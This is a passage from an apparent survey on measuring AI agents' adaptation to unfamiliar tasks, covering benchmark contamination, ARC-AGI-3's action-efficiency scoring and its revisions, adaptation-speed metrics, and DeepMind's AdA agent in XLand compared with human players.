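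The same researchers found that someone had replaced Meta-World's reward functions without documenting the change. In one task, the reward for success was around 1,200 in the old version and 10 in the new one. RL², which takes its rewards as input, did much worse on the held-out tasks with the old version. Two papers could therefore report different results for the same agent on the same five tasks only because they used different versions of Meta-World.

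### How a test stops being new

A test can stop being novel even if the agent has never seen its exact environments. Anand and colleagues trained a game-playing agent on different numbers of Procgen levels and tested it on new levels. Scores run from about 0 to a maximum of 1.

| Training levels per game | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
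| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Each figure comes from only one to five training runs, but the pattern is clear. The agent's score on familiar levels hardly changed, while its score on new levels rose almost tenfold. With unlimited training levels, almost any new level resembles some that the agent has already played. This is useful if the aim is an agent that plays those 16 games well. But the more densely training covers the possible levels, the less we can infer from the agent's score on new levels about how it would cope with something unfamiliar.

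The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened to its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In their puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation kept the puzzles for official scoring private and made each one different, so models could not simply memorise the answers.

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how developers could get around this protection. They ask a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. If the public and private puzzles are similar enough, a model trained this way will have practised on puzzles close to most of the private ones, and will have much less to work out during the test.

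The paper's evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which colour each number stood for. Yet in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. This strongly suggests that it had trained on ARC-AGI material. It doesn't show that the material included millions of imitation puzzles, since the model could have learned the colours from the public ones. It also doesn't show how much the training raised the model's score. The foundation leaves open whether any such training was deliberate.

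Some developers have openly trained on imitation puzzles. The team that won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, with a score of 24%, generated synthetic data to train a fairly small model, then trained it further during the test.

A model can also learn about a game without playing it. Its pretraining data may include the game's source code, written guides or recordings of people playing. A guide that explains the goal removes the need to discover it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) discusses this risk for agents that scored close to the maximum on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Two of the models came out after the games became public. The experimenters withheld the benchmark's name and each game's identity, but a model might still recognise a game from how it looks or responds. They therefore treat the results as evidence about the public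 games only.

### How ARC-AGI-3 tries to stay new

The foundation published 25 of its ARC-AGI-3 environments and kept 110 private, whereas in ARC-AGI-2 public tasks outnumbered private ones by about ten to one. It uses 55 of the private environments to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the companies' systems. The other 55 are for its competition, and very few partners have access to them.

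Keeping environments secret would achieve little if they closely resembled the public ones, so the designers made the private games harder, with a wider range of mechanics and limited overlap with the public set. Practice on the public games should therefore help less than it did with the earlier benchmarks. The foundation also leaves public games out of its official scores, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying recorded human moves.

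The designers also checked that the environments differed from one another. They asked whether one program could solve two environments while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If L(A) and L(B) are the lengths of the separate programs and L(A,B) is the length of the shared one, a pair is probably too similar when

L(A,B) ≤ ½ × [L(A) + L(B)]

For example, if the separate programs have 400 lines each, a shared program of 400 lines or fewer means the environments are too alike, because a program that short can cover both only if they have a lot in common.

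This is a lenient test. Any program that solves both environments also solves each one alone, so if the separate programs are already as short as possible, the shared program cannot be shorter than the longer of the two. It can meet the 50% threshold only if both separate programs have the same length and a single program of that length solves both environments. With the shortest possible programs, the test therefore rejects only near-duplicates, and two games could share many rules and still pass. In practice, nobody can be sure of having found the shortest program, so the result also depends on how concisely the programmers write. The test compares environments only with each other, so it cannot detect whether one resembles a game in a model's training data. To prevent that, the designers relied on their own efforts to avoid similarities with existing video games.

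The private environments are not available for general academic use, so *Schema* reports results on the 25 public games, as does *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026). Its developers built most of their agent while working with just one of those games, and they acknowledge that only the private environments can directly test how well their approach generalises.

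### New to the system or new to its developers

An environment can be new to an agent but familiar to the agent's developers. If they know what a test involves, they can build that knowledge into the agent's training, instructions or harness (the software that feeds it observations and passes on its actions). The agent then has less to discover, even if it has never seen that environment.

In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), for example, the prompt for every ARC-AGI-3 game states that later levels usually extend the mechanics of earlier ones and that the game is deterministic, so the same actions from the start of a level always produce the same result. The agent therefore doesn't need to repeat an action to check whether its effect was due to chance, and it can expect old rules to still apply on the next level. The agent doesn't know the individual game's rules, but it starts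 with facts about ARC-AGI-3 that someone else discovered.

In its official tests, the foundation gives models much less help. Its prompt explains that the model is playing a game and should try to win, and how to submit an action. The foundation also aims to report results only for models that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, whether by training them on imitation games or by giving them strategies for this type of puzzle. It describes this as a test of "developer-aware generalization", which is ARC-AGI creator François Chollet's term for success on tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system.

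Most held-out tests of control agents do not meet this standard. The five held-out tasks in ML45 have been public since 2019, so anyone building an agent for the benchmark can look them up. Polubarov and colleagues chose many of their 46 held-out tasks themselves, and AdA's developers designed test puzzles for their own agent. These tests can still measure how quickly an agent learns something absent from its training. They are weaker evidence of how it would handle a problem its developers had not anticipated, because their choices of training tasks, observations and rewards may have made the test easier.

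## How is adaptation speed calculated?

When an agent attempts a held-out task several times, it gets one score per trial. Testers usually reduce these scores to a single number so they can compare agents. They can do this in several ways, and two methods may rank the same agents in opposite orders.

### Two agents compared

Suppose that two agents each attempt an unfamiliar task five times, and that the best achievable score is 1.00.

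| Agent | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Agent A does well from the start and barely improves, while agent B starts badly and improves a lot. The next table shows five measures for each agent. S(k) is the score on trial k, and S* is the best achievable score.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | Better agent |
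|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-trial score | S(5) | 0.85 | 0.80 | A |
| Gain | S(5) − S(1) | 0.05 | 0.70 | B |
| Gain as a share of the room left | [S(5) − S(1)] / [S* − S(1)] | 25% | 78% | B |
| Trials to a threshold of 0.80 | Smallest k with S(k) ≥ 0.80 | 1 | 5 | A |
| Cumulative regret | Sum of S* − S(k) over all five trials | 0.87 | 2.38 | A |

The last-trial score measures how well an agent performs after practice, but not how much the practice helped. An agent with no memory that scored 0.85 every time would get the same last-trial score as A.

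Gain measures only the improvement, but an agent that starts near the top has little room to improve: A could have gained at most 0.20. Dividing the gain by the room left corrects for this, but makes the result sensitive to small errors in the first score when an agent starts well. If luck had raised both first scores by 0.02, A's share would drop from 25% to 17%, while B's would hardly change. For an agent that starts at 1.00, like the robot that matched lids by eye, the formula divides zero by zero.

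The number of trials needed to reach a threshold depends on where the tester sets it. At 0.85, A needs five trials and B doesn't reach it. If each agent must instead close half of its initial shortfall, B does so on trial 3 and A doesn't. The tester also needs a rule for runs that never reach the threshold. If the tester averages only the successes, an agent that needs two trials on half of the tasks and fails on the rest looks faster than one that solves every task in three.

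Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall from the best achievable score. For A, this is 0.20 + 0.19 + 0.17 + 0.16 + 0.15 = 0.87. We can split the regret over n trials into a part that depends on the starting level and a part that depends on learning:

R(n) = n × [S* − S(1)] − Σ [S(k) − S(1)]

The term before the minus sign is the regret an agent would have if it never improved on its first score. The sum after the minus sign is the amount by which learning reduced that regret. A's regret is 1.00 − 0.13 = 0.87, and B's is 4.50 − 2.12 = 2.38. A has less regret because it started at a higher level, although learning reduced B's regret by about 16 times as much.

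The length of the test also affects which agent has the lower cumulative regret. If A stays at 0.85 after the fifth trial while B keeps removing 30% of its remaining shortfall on each trial, B scores higher from trial 6 onwards, but its cumulative regret stays above A's until trial 19.

Regret is a sensible measure when poor attempts do damage, for example if a robot breaks a jar each time it fails. It is a poor measure of learning, because a skilled agent that learns nothing can have low regret. Gain measures learning better, as long as the tester also reports S(1). If the tester publishes the whole adaptation curve, readers can calculate any of the five measures.

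### Trials, actions and seconds

Trials can differ greatly in how much experience they provide. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trial length depends on the task, so three trials can give the agent, AdA, anywhere from half a minute to two minutes of practice. The simulation runs at 30 frames per second and AdA observes every fourth frame, so it gets between 75 and 300 steps per trial. Each trial runs until its time is up, even if AdA reaches the goal early. AdA earns reward only while the goal is satisfied, so a higher score can mean that it succeeds more often, sooner, or both.

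The same run can also look longer or shorter depending on whether it is measured in actions or hours. *Schema* includes a test on MazeBench, a simulated world of 256 rooms in which players solve puzzles to collect gems. The top 50 human players averaged 37.2 hours and 65,876 actions. The agent ran for about as long, 36 hours, but took less than half as many actions, 27,819.

Some tests count mistakes instead. In DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, an agent can lose a life by answering wrongly, and *Schema* reports the number of lives lost. An agent that makes many safe experiments before it answers will score better on this measure than on a count of actions.

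Measures of adaptation speed usually leave out the time an agent spends thinking. ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves that an agent submits to the game, so reasoning and calls to other software don't affect the score. This makes a large difference for an agent that can simulate the game. In one example from *Schema*, the agent wrote a program that predicted how a game would respond, then searched 795 distinct simulated states to find a 15-step route to the goal, without using any actions in the search. An action count therefore measures how much an agent needs to interact with the environment, but is a poor guide to how long it takes or how much computation it uses. ARC Prize's leaderboard partly makes up for this by plotting each score against the cost of the run.

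The rule matters even more in games that normally run in real time. *VISTA* (Han, Hu et al., 2026) describes the rules of AI GameStore, a collection of browser games. People get two minutes per game and cannot pause. A model gets the same amount of game time and makes 120 decisions, one per second of play, but the game pauses while the model computes each decision.

### Knowing how many trials remain

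An agent should explore more if it will have time to use what it finds. In Wang and colleagues' eleven-lever problem, one lever reveals which other lever is best, and it is worth pulling only if the agent has pulls left afterwards. Two pulls in total are enough, because starting with that lever gives an expected total of 5.55, compared with 3.2 for trying the others.

The agent's first score therefore depends on how many pulls it expects. A perfect agent earns 1.4 on average if the tester announces one pull. If the tester announces two, it pulls the informative lever first, earning 0.55 on average, and then the best lever, earning 5. Its gain is 4.45 if S(1) comes from the two-pull test, but 3.6 if S(1) comes from a separate one-pull test.

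AdA's developers ran a separate test for each value of k, giving the agent an episode of k trials and recording its score on the last one. AdA's network receives information about the trial and the time, which can help the agent stop exploring at the right time. The resulting curve shows what the agent can achieve with a given amount of practice. Scores from successive trials of one long episode may form a different curve, because the agent may use the early trials to experiment.

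### The top of the scale

Rewards differ from task to task, so testers usually divide them by a reference value before averaging. Suppose an agent earns 30 points on a task where an expert earns 50, another agent that has had further training on the task earns 40, and a typical person earns 20. Its score is 60%, 75% or 150%, depending on the reference. Testers often also set random behaviour to zero:

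score = (agent's reward − random reward) / (reference reward − random reward)

If random play earns 10 points in this example, the scores become 50%, 67% and 200%.

AdA's score is its reward divided by the reward of a version of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. The fine-tuned version's reward serves as an approximation of performance after unlimited practice. This is practical when nobody knows the maximum reward, but it isn't a true upper limit. If fine-tuning works badly on a task, the reference is too low and the score overstates how close AdA is to the maximum.

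A human reference score depends on who the players are and how they play. GameWorld, another set of browser games that Han and colleagues used, has reference scores from only two people. One had never seen the games, and the other had studied the rules and practised the controls. The novice is the fairer comparison for an agent that is also new to the games, but one person's scores are an unreliable standard.

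Human players in the AdA study reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The researchers therefore also plotted a version of the results in which they divided each group's scores by its own maximum. Doing the same with the two agents above gives this:

| Agent | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

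Both players now finish at 1.00, so A's higher final score is no longer visible. This version shows how soon each player approaches its own best performance, but not whose best is higher.

### Averaging over tasks

An agent may adapt quickly to some tasks and not at all to others, so the type of average matters. Suppose that after five trials, agent C scores 0.90 on eight tasks and 0.10 on four, while agent D scores 0.70 on all twelve. D has the higher mean (0.70 versus about 0.63), but C has the higher median (0.90 versus 0.70).

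| Average | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 20th percentile | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The median is the middle score, so C's four failures don't affect it. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores, which leaves out three of C's failures and includes one. This makes it less sensitive to a few extreme results, but on a varied set of tasks those results may be the interesting ones. The 20th percentile, the score an agent reaches or exceeds on about 80% of tasks, clearly shows C's weakness.

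The AdA paper reports both the median and the 20th percentile across tasks for many of its experiments. These curves don't follow any particular task. The task at the 20th percentile after one trial may not be the one at that percentile after five, so a rise in the 20th-percentile curve doesn't measure improvement on a typical difficult task.

AI GameStore combines the ten game scores using a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product. The median human score on each game is 100. Nine games at 100 and one at 1 give an overall score of 63, whereas the ordinary mean would be about 90. The benchmark raises any score below 1 to 1, because a single zero would make the overall score zero.

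### Relative Human Action Efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 combines many of these choices in a measure called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). It is closest to counting trials to a threshold, but it counts actions instead of trials, uses the end of a level as the threshold, and compares the result with a human standard.

The calculation starts with each level. If the human baseline is h actions and the agent finishes the level in a actions, its score for that level is

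s = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. For finished levels, *ARC-AGI-3* squares the ratio of human baseline actions to agent actions, to penalise inefficient play more heavily. An agent that uses twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore gets 25%, rather than the 50% that the designers considered too generous, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%.

The scores for the levels then form a weighted average. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because early levels are easy and an agent may finish them by luck. If the agent completes the first k of n levels, the score for the game is

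E = min[(1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1 × s₁ + … + n × sₙ) / (1 + … + n)]

The part before the comma is a limit that depends on how many levels the agent finished, so very efficient play on early levels can't make up for later levels it never completed. The total score is the ordinary mean over all games.

Suppose an agent finishes every level using twice as many actions as a human. Each level scores (1/2)² = 25%, so the weighted average is also 25%. Another agent plays a game with five levels, finishes the first three at human efficiency and then gets stuck. It scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, which is higher than the first agent's score even though it did not finish the game.

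Very different agents can get the same score. An agent that finished only the first three levels, using about 26% more actions than the human baseline, would also get 25%. In ARC Prize's competition before the full release, one entry completed five levels in 11,890 actions and scored 8.04%. Another completed 13 levels in 109,108 actions and scored 6.71%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). That competition used an earlier version of the score, which also combined progress and efficiency.

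The five-level examples come from *ARC-AGI-3*, although its design rules require at least six levels and the public games have six to ten. Finishing the first three levels at human efficiency is worth 29% in a six-level game and only 11% in a ten-level game.

RHAE counts the actions an agent takes to explore as well as those it takes to carry out a plan. It doesn't compare an agent's early and later performance, so it can't separate learning from prior knowledge. An agent that already knew the rules would do extremely well, as A did on regret. ARC Prize also estimates the fewest actions a fully informed player would need, which helps show how many actions people use to explore, but this estimate isn't part of the score.

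### The cut-off at five times the human count

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model when it has used five times the human baseline on a level. Finishing the level at that point would earn only (1/5)² = 4%, so *ARC-AGI-3* calls the cut-off's effect on scores negligible.

This is right for the level itself, but an agent stopped there never reaches the later levels. For example, an agent might be able to play four of the five levels at human efficiency but need six times the human count on level 3. It would score (1 + 2 + 3/36 + 4 + 5)/15, or about 81%, without the cut-off, but only 3/15, or 20%, with it.

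Many of Han and colleagues' runs with a simple harness ended at the action limit or at a 12-hour time limit. When they allowed 2,000 actions and 48 hours per game, the score rose from 47.32 to 51.66. They raised both limits together, so the result doesn't show how much of the increase came from extra actions. It does suggest that the limits can lower the score by several points for an agent that can finish later levels. They probably matter much less for models that score below 1%.

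### How the cap works

The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* differs from the one above. It applies the cap before squaring:

s = min(1.15, h/a)²

The highest possible level score would then be 1.15², or about 132%, but the text of the same paper gives a maximum of 115%.

The exponent in the printed formula is almost certainly in the wrong place, because other descriptions agree with the text. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives 1.15 as the maximum score for a level, and its software release notes (ARC Prize, 2026) describe an increase in the "per-level score cap" from 100% to 115%. Han and colleagues, who used the official scoring program, apply the cap after squaring, as does *Schema*.

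The difference can be large for strong agents. For example, an agent might use 20% fewer actions than the human baseline on the first four of five levels, but twice as many as the baseline on the last.

| Cap | Score on levels 1 to 4 | Score on level 5 | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, as at launch | 1.00 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 115%, applied after squaring | 1.15 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 115%, applied before squaring | 1.32 | 0.25 | 96.5% |

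When the cap is applied in the correct place, an agent reaches the maximum score for a level by using about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise the score. In *VISTA*, one agent scored 100 both on a game where it used 80% of the human action count and on one where it used 20%. Han and colleagues report total actions alongside RHAE to show such differences.

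### A moving human baseline

ARC Prize has changed the score several times. In the 2025 preview, the level score was the human count as a percentage of the agent's. ARC Prize added the square and the level weights to the software on 9 March 2026, shortly before the full release. At launch, the human baseline came from the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score above 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

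On 14 April, ARC Prize raised the cap and replaced the second-best player with the "upper median". This is the middle person when everyone who finished a level is ranked from fewest actions to most, or the second of the middle two if the number of finishers is even. That is the third person if four or five finish, and the sixth if all ten do.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and an unlucky choice ruled out the lowest action count. A very fast player might therefore have just guessed well. Under the old cap, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level except one would also still score below 100%.

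Squaring can make the effect on an individual run large. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions on every level, the second-fastest person took 20, and the upper-median person took 30. The table uses 20 as the baseline for the preview as well.

| Version | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 preview | 20/40 | 50% |
| March 2026 launch | (20/40)² | 25% |
| April 2026 revision | (30/40)² | 56% |

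The agent did exactly the same thing each time.

ARC Prize puts the overall effect of the April changes at half a percentage point, for both people and AI. The published scores of the models tested at launch changed by less than that. Between The Decoder's report and the April version of *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.37% to 0.40% and Grok 4.20 from 0.00% to 0.10%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. The average increase was less than a tenth of a point, but Opus 4.6 overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro.

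The new baseline can't be the only cause of the score changes. If ARC Prize took both baselines level by level, the upper-median player never used fewer actions than the second-best, so rescoring the same run could not have lowered GPT-5.4's result. A new baseline also can't change a score of exactly zero, because it only multiplies the scores of completed levels. New runs or changes to the games might explain the rest. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 public games on the same day, though the official model scores come from private games. It is safest not to compare ARC-AGI-3 scores from before and after 14 April without recalculating them from the original action counts.

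### What 100% means

The baseline for each level comes only from people who finished that level, and different people may set it on different levels, so a score of 100% does not mean average human performance. In the public game sp80, only two of 12 players finished every level, and the slower of those two set the baseline for the last level.

In *momom2's Shortform*, the pseudonymous critic estimated from published graphs that people average between 40% and 80%. The estimate is rough, but ARC Prize's completion data for the 25 public games is consistent with it. If the ten players who got furthest in each game received the highest game score their completed levels allowed, their average would be about 72%. The true average for all players must be lower, because many used more actions than the baseline and some players got less far in some games.

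RHAE gives partial credit to agents that use more actions than the human baseline, so the critic's other description of it, as almost a binary test of whether an agent matches the best human, is too strong, particularly since the April revision. An agent that finishes every level with 50% more actions than the baseline still gets 44%. But the score changes most quickly near human efficiency. Cutting actions from five times the human count to twice the human count adds 21 percentage points, while cutting them from twice the human count to an equal count adds 75. RHAE is therefore better at separating agents close to the human baseline than at showing progress among those far from it.

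## How quickly do agents trained by reward in large simulated worlds adapt?

AdA, DeepMind's 2023 Adaptive Agent, is still the standard example of an agent that learned to adapt through reward in a large simulated world. It improved on most unfamiliar tasks within minutes, over a few trials. DeepMind had 100 people play 30 of the tasks and concluded that AdA adapted about as quickly as the players did. Later agents have longer memories and need less training, but they have mostly learned in narrower worlds.

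### A world with hidden rules

AdA trained in XLand 2.0, a simulated world of plateaus, ledges and simple coloured objects. Each task sets a goal, such as holding a black cube, and AdA earns reward while it satisfies the goal. Its inputs are a first-person image of 72 by 96 pixels and the goal in coded form.

The difficulty comes from production rules, which change objects when a condition is met. For example, when a yellow sphere comes within a metre of a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear in their place. The player may see all of a rule, part of it or none of it. If the rule is hidden, the player has to bring the objects together to find out what happens.

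In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, a program built each single-player training task backwards from its goal. It picked a random goal and added one to four rules that the player must trigger in order. It then added up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead ends, which are rules that can destroy a necessary object and produce only useless ones. An agent that combines everything it finds will often make the task impossible for the rest of the trial. The system allows at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks, and the team sampled 25 billion of them to train its main single-player agent.

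Every trial of a task starts with the same objects in the same places, and only the agent's starting direction changes. A rising score can therefore come from remembering a route or from discovering a rule. Five of the 30 hand-made single-player tasks have no production rules, so the player just has to find an object and remember the way to it.

### One task, trial by trial

In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. Under two hidden rules, one pair of objects produces the cube and another combination destroys objects the player needs. The landscape makes the task harder because it limits visibility and has drops that the player can't climb back up.

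On the first trial, AdA cannot know which pair of objects is right, so it brings two together. If the cube appears, AdA can pick it up and earn reward until time runs out, but if the objects disappear, the trial is lost. Everything is reset for the second trial, so AdA can repeat what worked or try something else. When given one or two trials, AdA did try different combinations, and it reached either the solution or a dead end.

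After finding the solution, AdA kept improving, because a faster route leaves more time to earn reward. In a 30-second trial, an agent that gets the cube after 20 seconds can hold it for 10 seconds. Getting it after 10 seconds on the next trial doubles the reward. When AdA had eight trials, its score on the last one was close to that of a version fine-tuned on the hand-made tasks.

Another task, Two Doors, depends more purely on memory. The goal object is behind one of two large objects at opposite ends of the world, and the player has time to reach only one. A player can't do better than 50% on average on the first trial, but one that remembers the result can choose correctly on every later trial.

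### How the team trained AdA

AdA learned through memory-based meta-reinforcement learning, the method behind RL². Each training episode had one to six trials. Three additions made the method work on a much larger scale.

AdA's memory was a Transformer-XL, a type of transformer that stores the results of earlier processing and can use them at each new step. The main agents' memory reached back about 1,800 steps, enough for six of the longest trials or 24 of the shortest.

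Second, the team chose training tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA at the time. One method, no-op filtering, compared AdA with a policy that did nothing, over ten attempts each. A task passed if AdA's results differed from those of doing nothing, varied between attempts and weren't already good. The other method, prioritised level replay, kept an archive of 1,000 tasks on which AdA's predictions of its own future reward were least accurate. The error at each step was

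|r + γ × v(next) − v(now)|

where v(now) is the total future reward AdA expected before the step, r is the reward it received, v(next) is what it expected afterwards, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. For example, if AdA expected 5, received 1 and then expected another 7, the error would be about 3. The team used errors from the last trial only, because a large error on an early trial may just mean that AdA was still exploring.

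Third, for its first four billion steps, AdA learned from reward and also through distillation, which meant matching the probabilities that a smaller agent gave to each action.

The version of AdA that the team compared with people had 353 million parameters, 169 million of them in its Transformer. Its teacher trained for 25 billion steps, and then AdA trained for 100 billion. This took about five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised chips, and AdA was still improving at the end. Its 100 billion steps equal more than 100 years of continuous play if a step is one frame of the simulation, or more than 400 years if a step is one of AdA's decisions, which came every fourth frame.

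### Scores on held-out tasks

The team tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the same program that generated its training tasks. The landscapes were new, and the team checked that no test task had the same goal and rules as a training task. But the objects, controls and kinds of rules were familiar, so these tasks mostly tested new layouts and combinations. The team also designed 58 tasks by hand, 30 for one player and 28 for two, to require a wide range of behaviours. The team gave AdA 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 trials, although training had included at most six.

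Extra trials raised AdA's last-trial score on more than 80% of the 1,000 tasks. Scores rose most between one trial and two, but continued to rise after that. AdA's first-trial score matched that of an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not made it worse on its first try at a task.

AdA apparently didn't use its information about the number of remaining trials to plan its exploration. Its first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial or eight. An ideal agent might accept a lower first score to gain information, as in the problem with eleven levers. The team suggests that such a sacrifice may never be worthwhile in XLand, or that training discouraged it, because AdA learned from the rewards of every trial, with less weight on later ones.

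A separate agent trained on a mixture of one-player and two-player tasks, and two copies of it then played together. Their scores improved with more trials on almost 90% of the two-player test tasks. In one hand-made task, an opaque wall separates the players, and they have to pass three objects over it in a particular order. With more trials, the copies coordinated their movements and divided the work. On 216 tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies did much better than one copy with a partner that acted at random. Some of that difference may not come from teamwork, because a random partner can also get in the way.

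### What AdA's adaptation depended on

The team trained other versions of AdA to find out which parts of the method mattered.

| What the team changed | Versions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | Recurrent network, recurrent network with attention, Transformer-XL | The plain recurrent network failed to adapt; adding attention recovered most of the difference; Transformer-XL did best |
| Choice of tasks | Random, no-op filtering, prioritised level replay | Both selection methods did far better than random choice; replay did best, especially with many trials |
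| Model size | 6 million to 265 million Transformer parameters | Larger models scored higher, especially after several trials |
| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memories helped, especially after several trials |
| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores, and the larger of two models benefited more |
| Teacher | With or without | Without one, the 265-million model did much worse than a 23-million model; with one, it did better |
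| Trials per training episode | Up to 6 or up to 24 | With up to 6, improvement stopped by about 13 trials; with up to 24 and a longer memory, it continued for over 30 minutes of play |

Attention lets a network refer directly to particular moments in its past instead of relying on a compressed hidden state. This seems to help even when the memory is already long enough to hold every trial. Five trials last at most 1,500 steps, yet scores after five trials kept rising as memory length increased from 1,800 to 4,200 steps.

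The model-size results compare agents trained for the same number of steps, which took more computation for larger models. When the team compared agents with equal total computation, models with about 57 million Transformer parameters did best, and larger models did worse. The team suspected that its largest models ran inefficiently during play. When it counted only the computation spent on learning, larger models were still better.

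Training on many tasks also wasn't enough if the tasks were too simple. When the team trained agents in a single empty room with thousands of different starting arrangements of objects, performance fell as models grew beyond 42 million Transformer parameters. For agents trained in varied landscapes, performance improved up to 75 million parameters, the largest size in that comparison. But the two groups had different teachers, so the landscape may not explain the whole difference.

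Most of these comparisons used one training run per version. Across five training runs of a smaller AdA, the median score had a standard deviation of at most 0.04, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger effects.

### Learning from a demonstration

AdA could also learn from another player's actions, although its training had included no demonstrations. In one test, a fine-tuned agent controlled AdA's body on the first trial while AdA received its usual observations. AdA then took over, and its median score was higher than without the demonstration for every number of trials tested. Its score on the second trial was lower than the demonstrator's on the first, so it didn't copy perfectly.

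Demonstrations helped most with short routes and with solutions that used one or two rules. With three or more rules, AdA usually remembered only some of them and went back to experimenting. Long routes were also a problem, probably because the demonstration didn't fit in its memory.

In one task, AdA can go left to a black cube or right to a yellow one. It tended to go to the black cube even when the goal was the yellow one, probably out of habit from training. After a demonstration, it went to the yellow cube. Without the demonstration, a tester might have attributed AdA's low early scores to slow learning, when they were partly due to a wrong first guess.

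The team also showed AdA demonstrations by human experts on six tasks. On two of them, AdA came close to the best possible score and did better than the person it had watched. But the demonstrations did not enable AdA to solve any task it could not already solve.

### The comparison with people

The team tested 100 people on the 30 hand-made single-player tasks. The description of the study doesn't include their ages, their video game experience or how the team recruited them. Each person had first worked through 23 practice tasks to learn the controls, the display and the basic mechanics of XLand, so they weren't complete beginners.

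Before each trial, the human players had unlimited time to read the goal and any visible rules, and they knew how many trials remained. They had the same view as AdA, but at a much higher resolution of 800 by 600 pixels. Because players would remember a task, each person played it only once, in an episode of one, two, three, five or eight trials. After some technical failures, about 19 people remained for each combination of task and number of trials.

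Both AdA and people improved with more trials. On most tasks, AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's, particularly over the first few trials. This is the evidence for the claim of "human-timescale adaptation", but several features of the study make an exact comparison difficult.

Human players could carry knowledge from one task to the next, whereas AdA started each task with an empty memory. Each player got the tasks in a different order, which spread this advantage across the tasks but didn't remove it. On average, a player had already seen about 14 other tasks before starting a new one.

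The hand-made tasks may have favoured AdA. AdA never trained on them, but the team used them to select the training settings for its best agent and could have chosen settings that happened to suit them. The team says it did little tuning, so the effect may be small. The 1,000 sampled tasks don't have this problem, but no people played them.

The lag that players reported also complicates the results. The team's second version of the results divides each group's scores by that group's own maximum, which corrects for lag only if lag reduces every score by the same proportion. But lag can also slow learning. If it leaves a player time to test only one pair of objects per trial instead of two, the player will need more trials to find the right pair, and the division won't correct for that.

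People and AdA also had different strengths, which the median across tasks doesn't show. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together by pushing with a third, without touching either of the first two. People could solve this, but AdA couldn't, even after a human demonstration. The fine-tuned AdA failed too. Situations like this were extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had almost no practice using one object to move another.

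AdA succeeded and people failed in a version of Small Workstation with every rule visible. The player has to combine eight objects on top of a plateau without knocking any over the edge. AdA's team thinks people failed because the controls were so demanding. If so, the low human scores are weak evidence of how quickly people learn.

### "As quickly as humans"

The AdA paper's abstract says that the agent adapts to new 3D problems "as quickly as humans". This is a reasonable summary if it means that AdA and trained human players improved over a similar number of trials on these 30 tasks. It doesn't count training before the test, which was at least a century of simulated play for AdA and 23 practice tasks for the human players.

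People also had prior experience, a lifetime of using objects and tools, but very little of it was in XLand, where AdA got all of its experience. Similar adaptation curves are therefore stronger evidence of broad learning ability in the people than in AdA. AdA's failure on Spacer Tool supports this, since people solved that problem and AdA's training had hardly covered it.

The rules in XLand also stay the same throughout an episode, so AdA's tests don't show whether it could recover from a rule change. Run and Ding see this gap in many tests on held-out tasks.

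### Cheaper worlds and open-source agents

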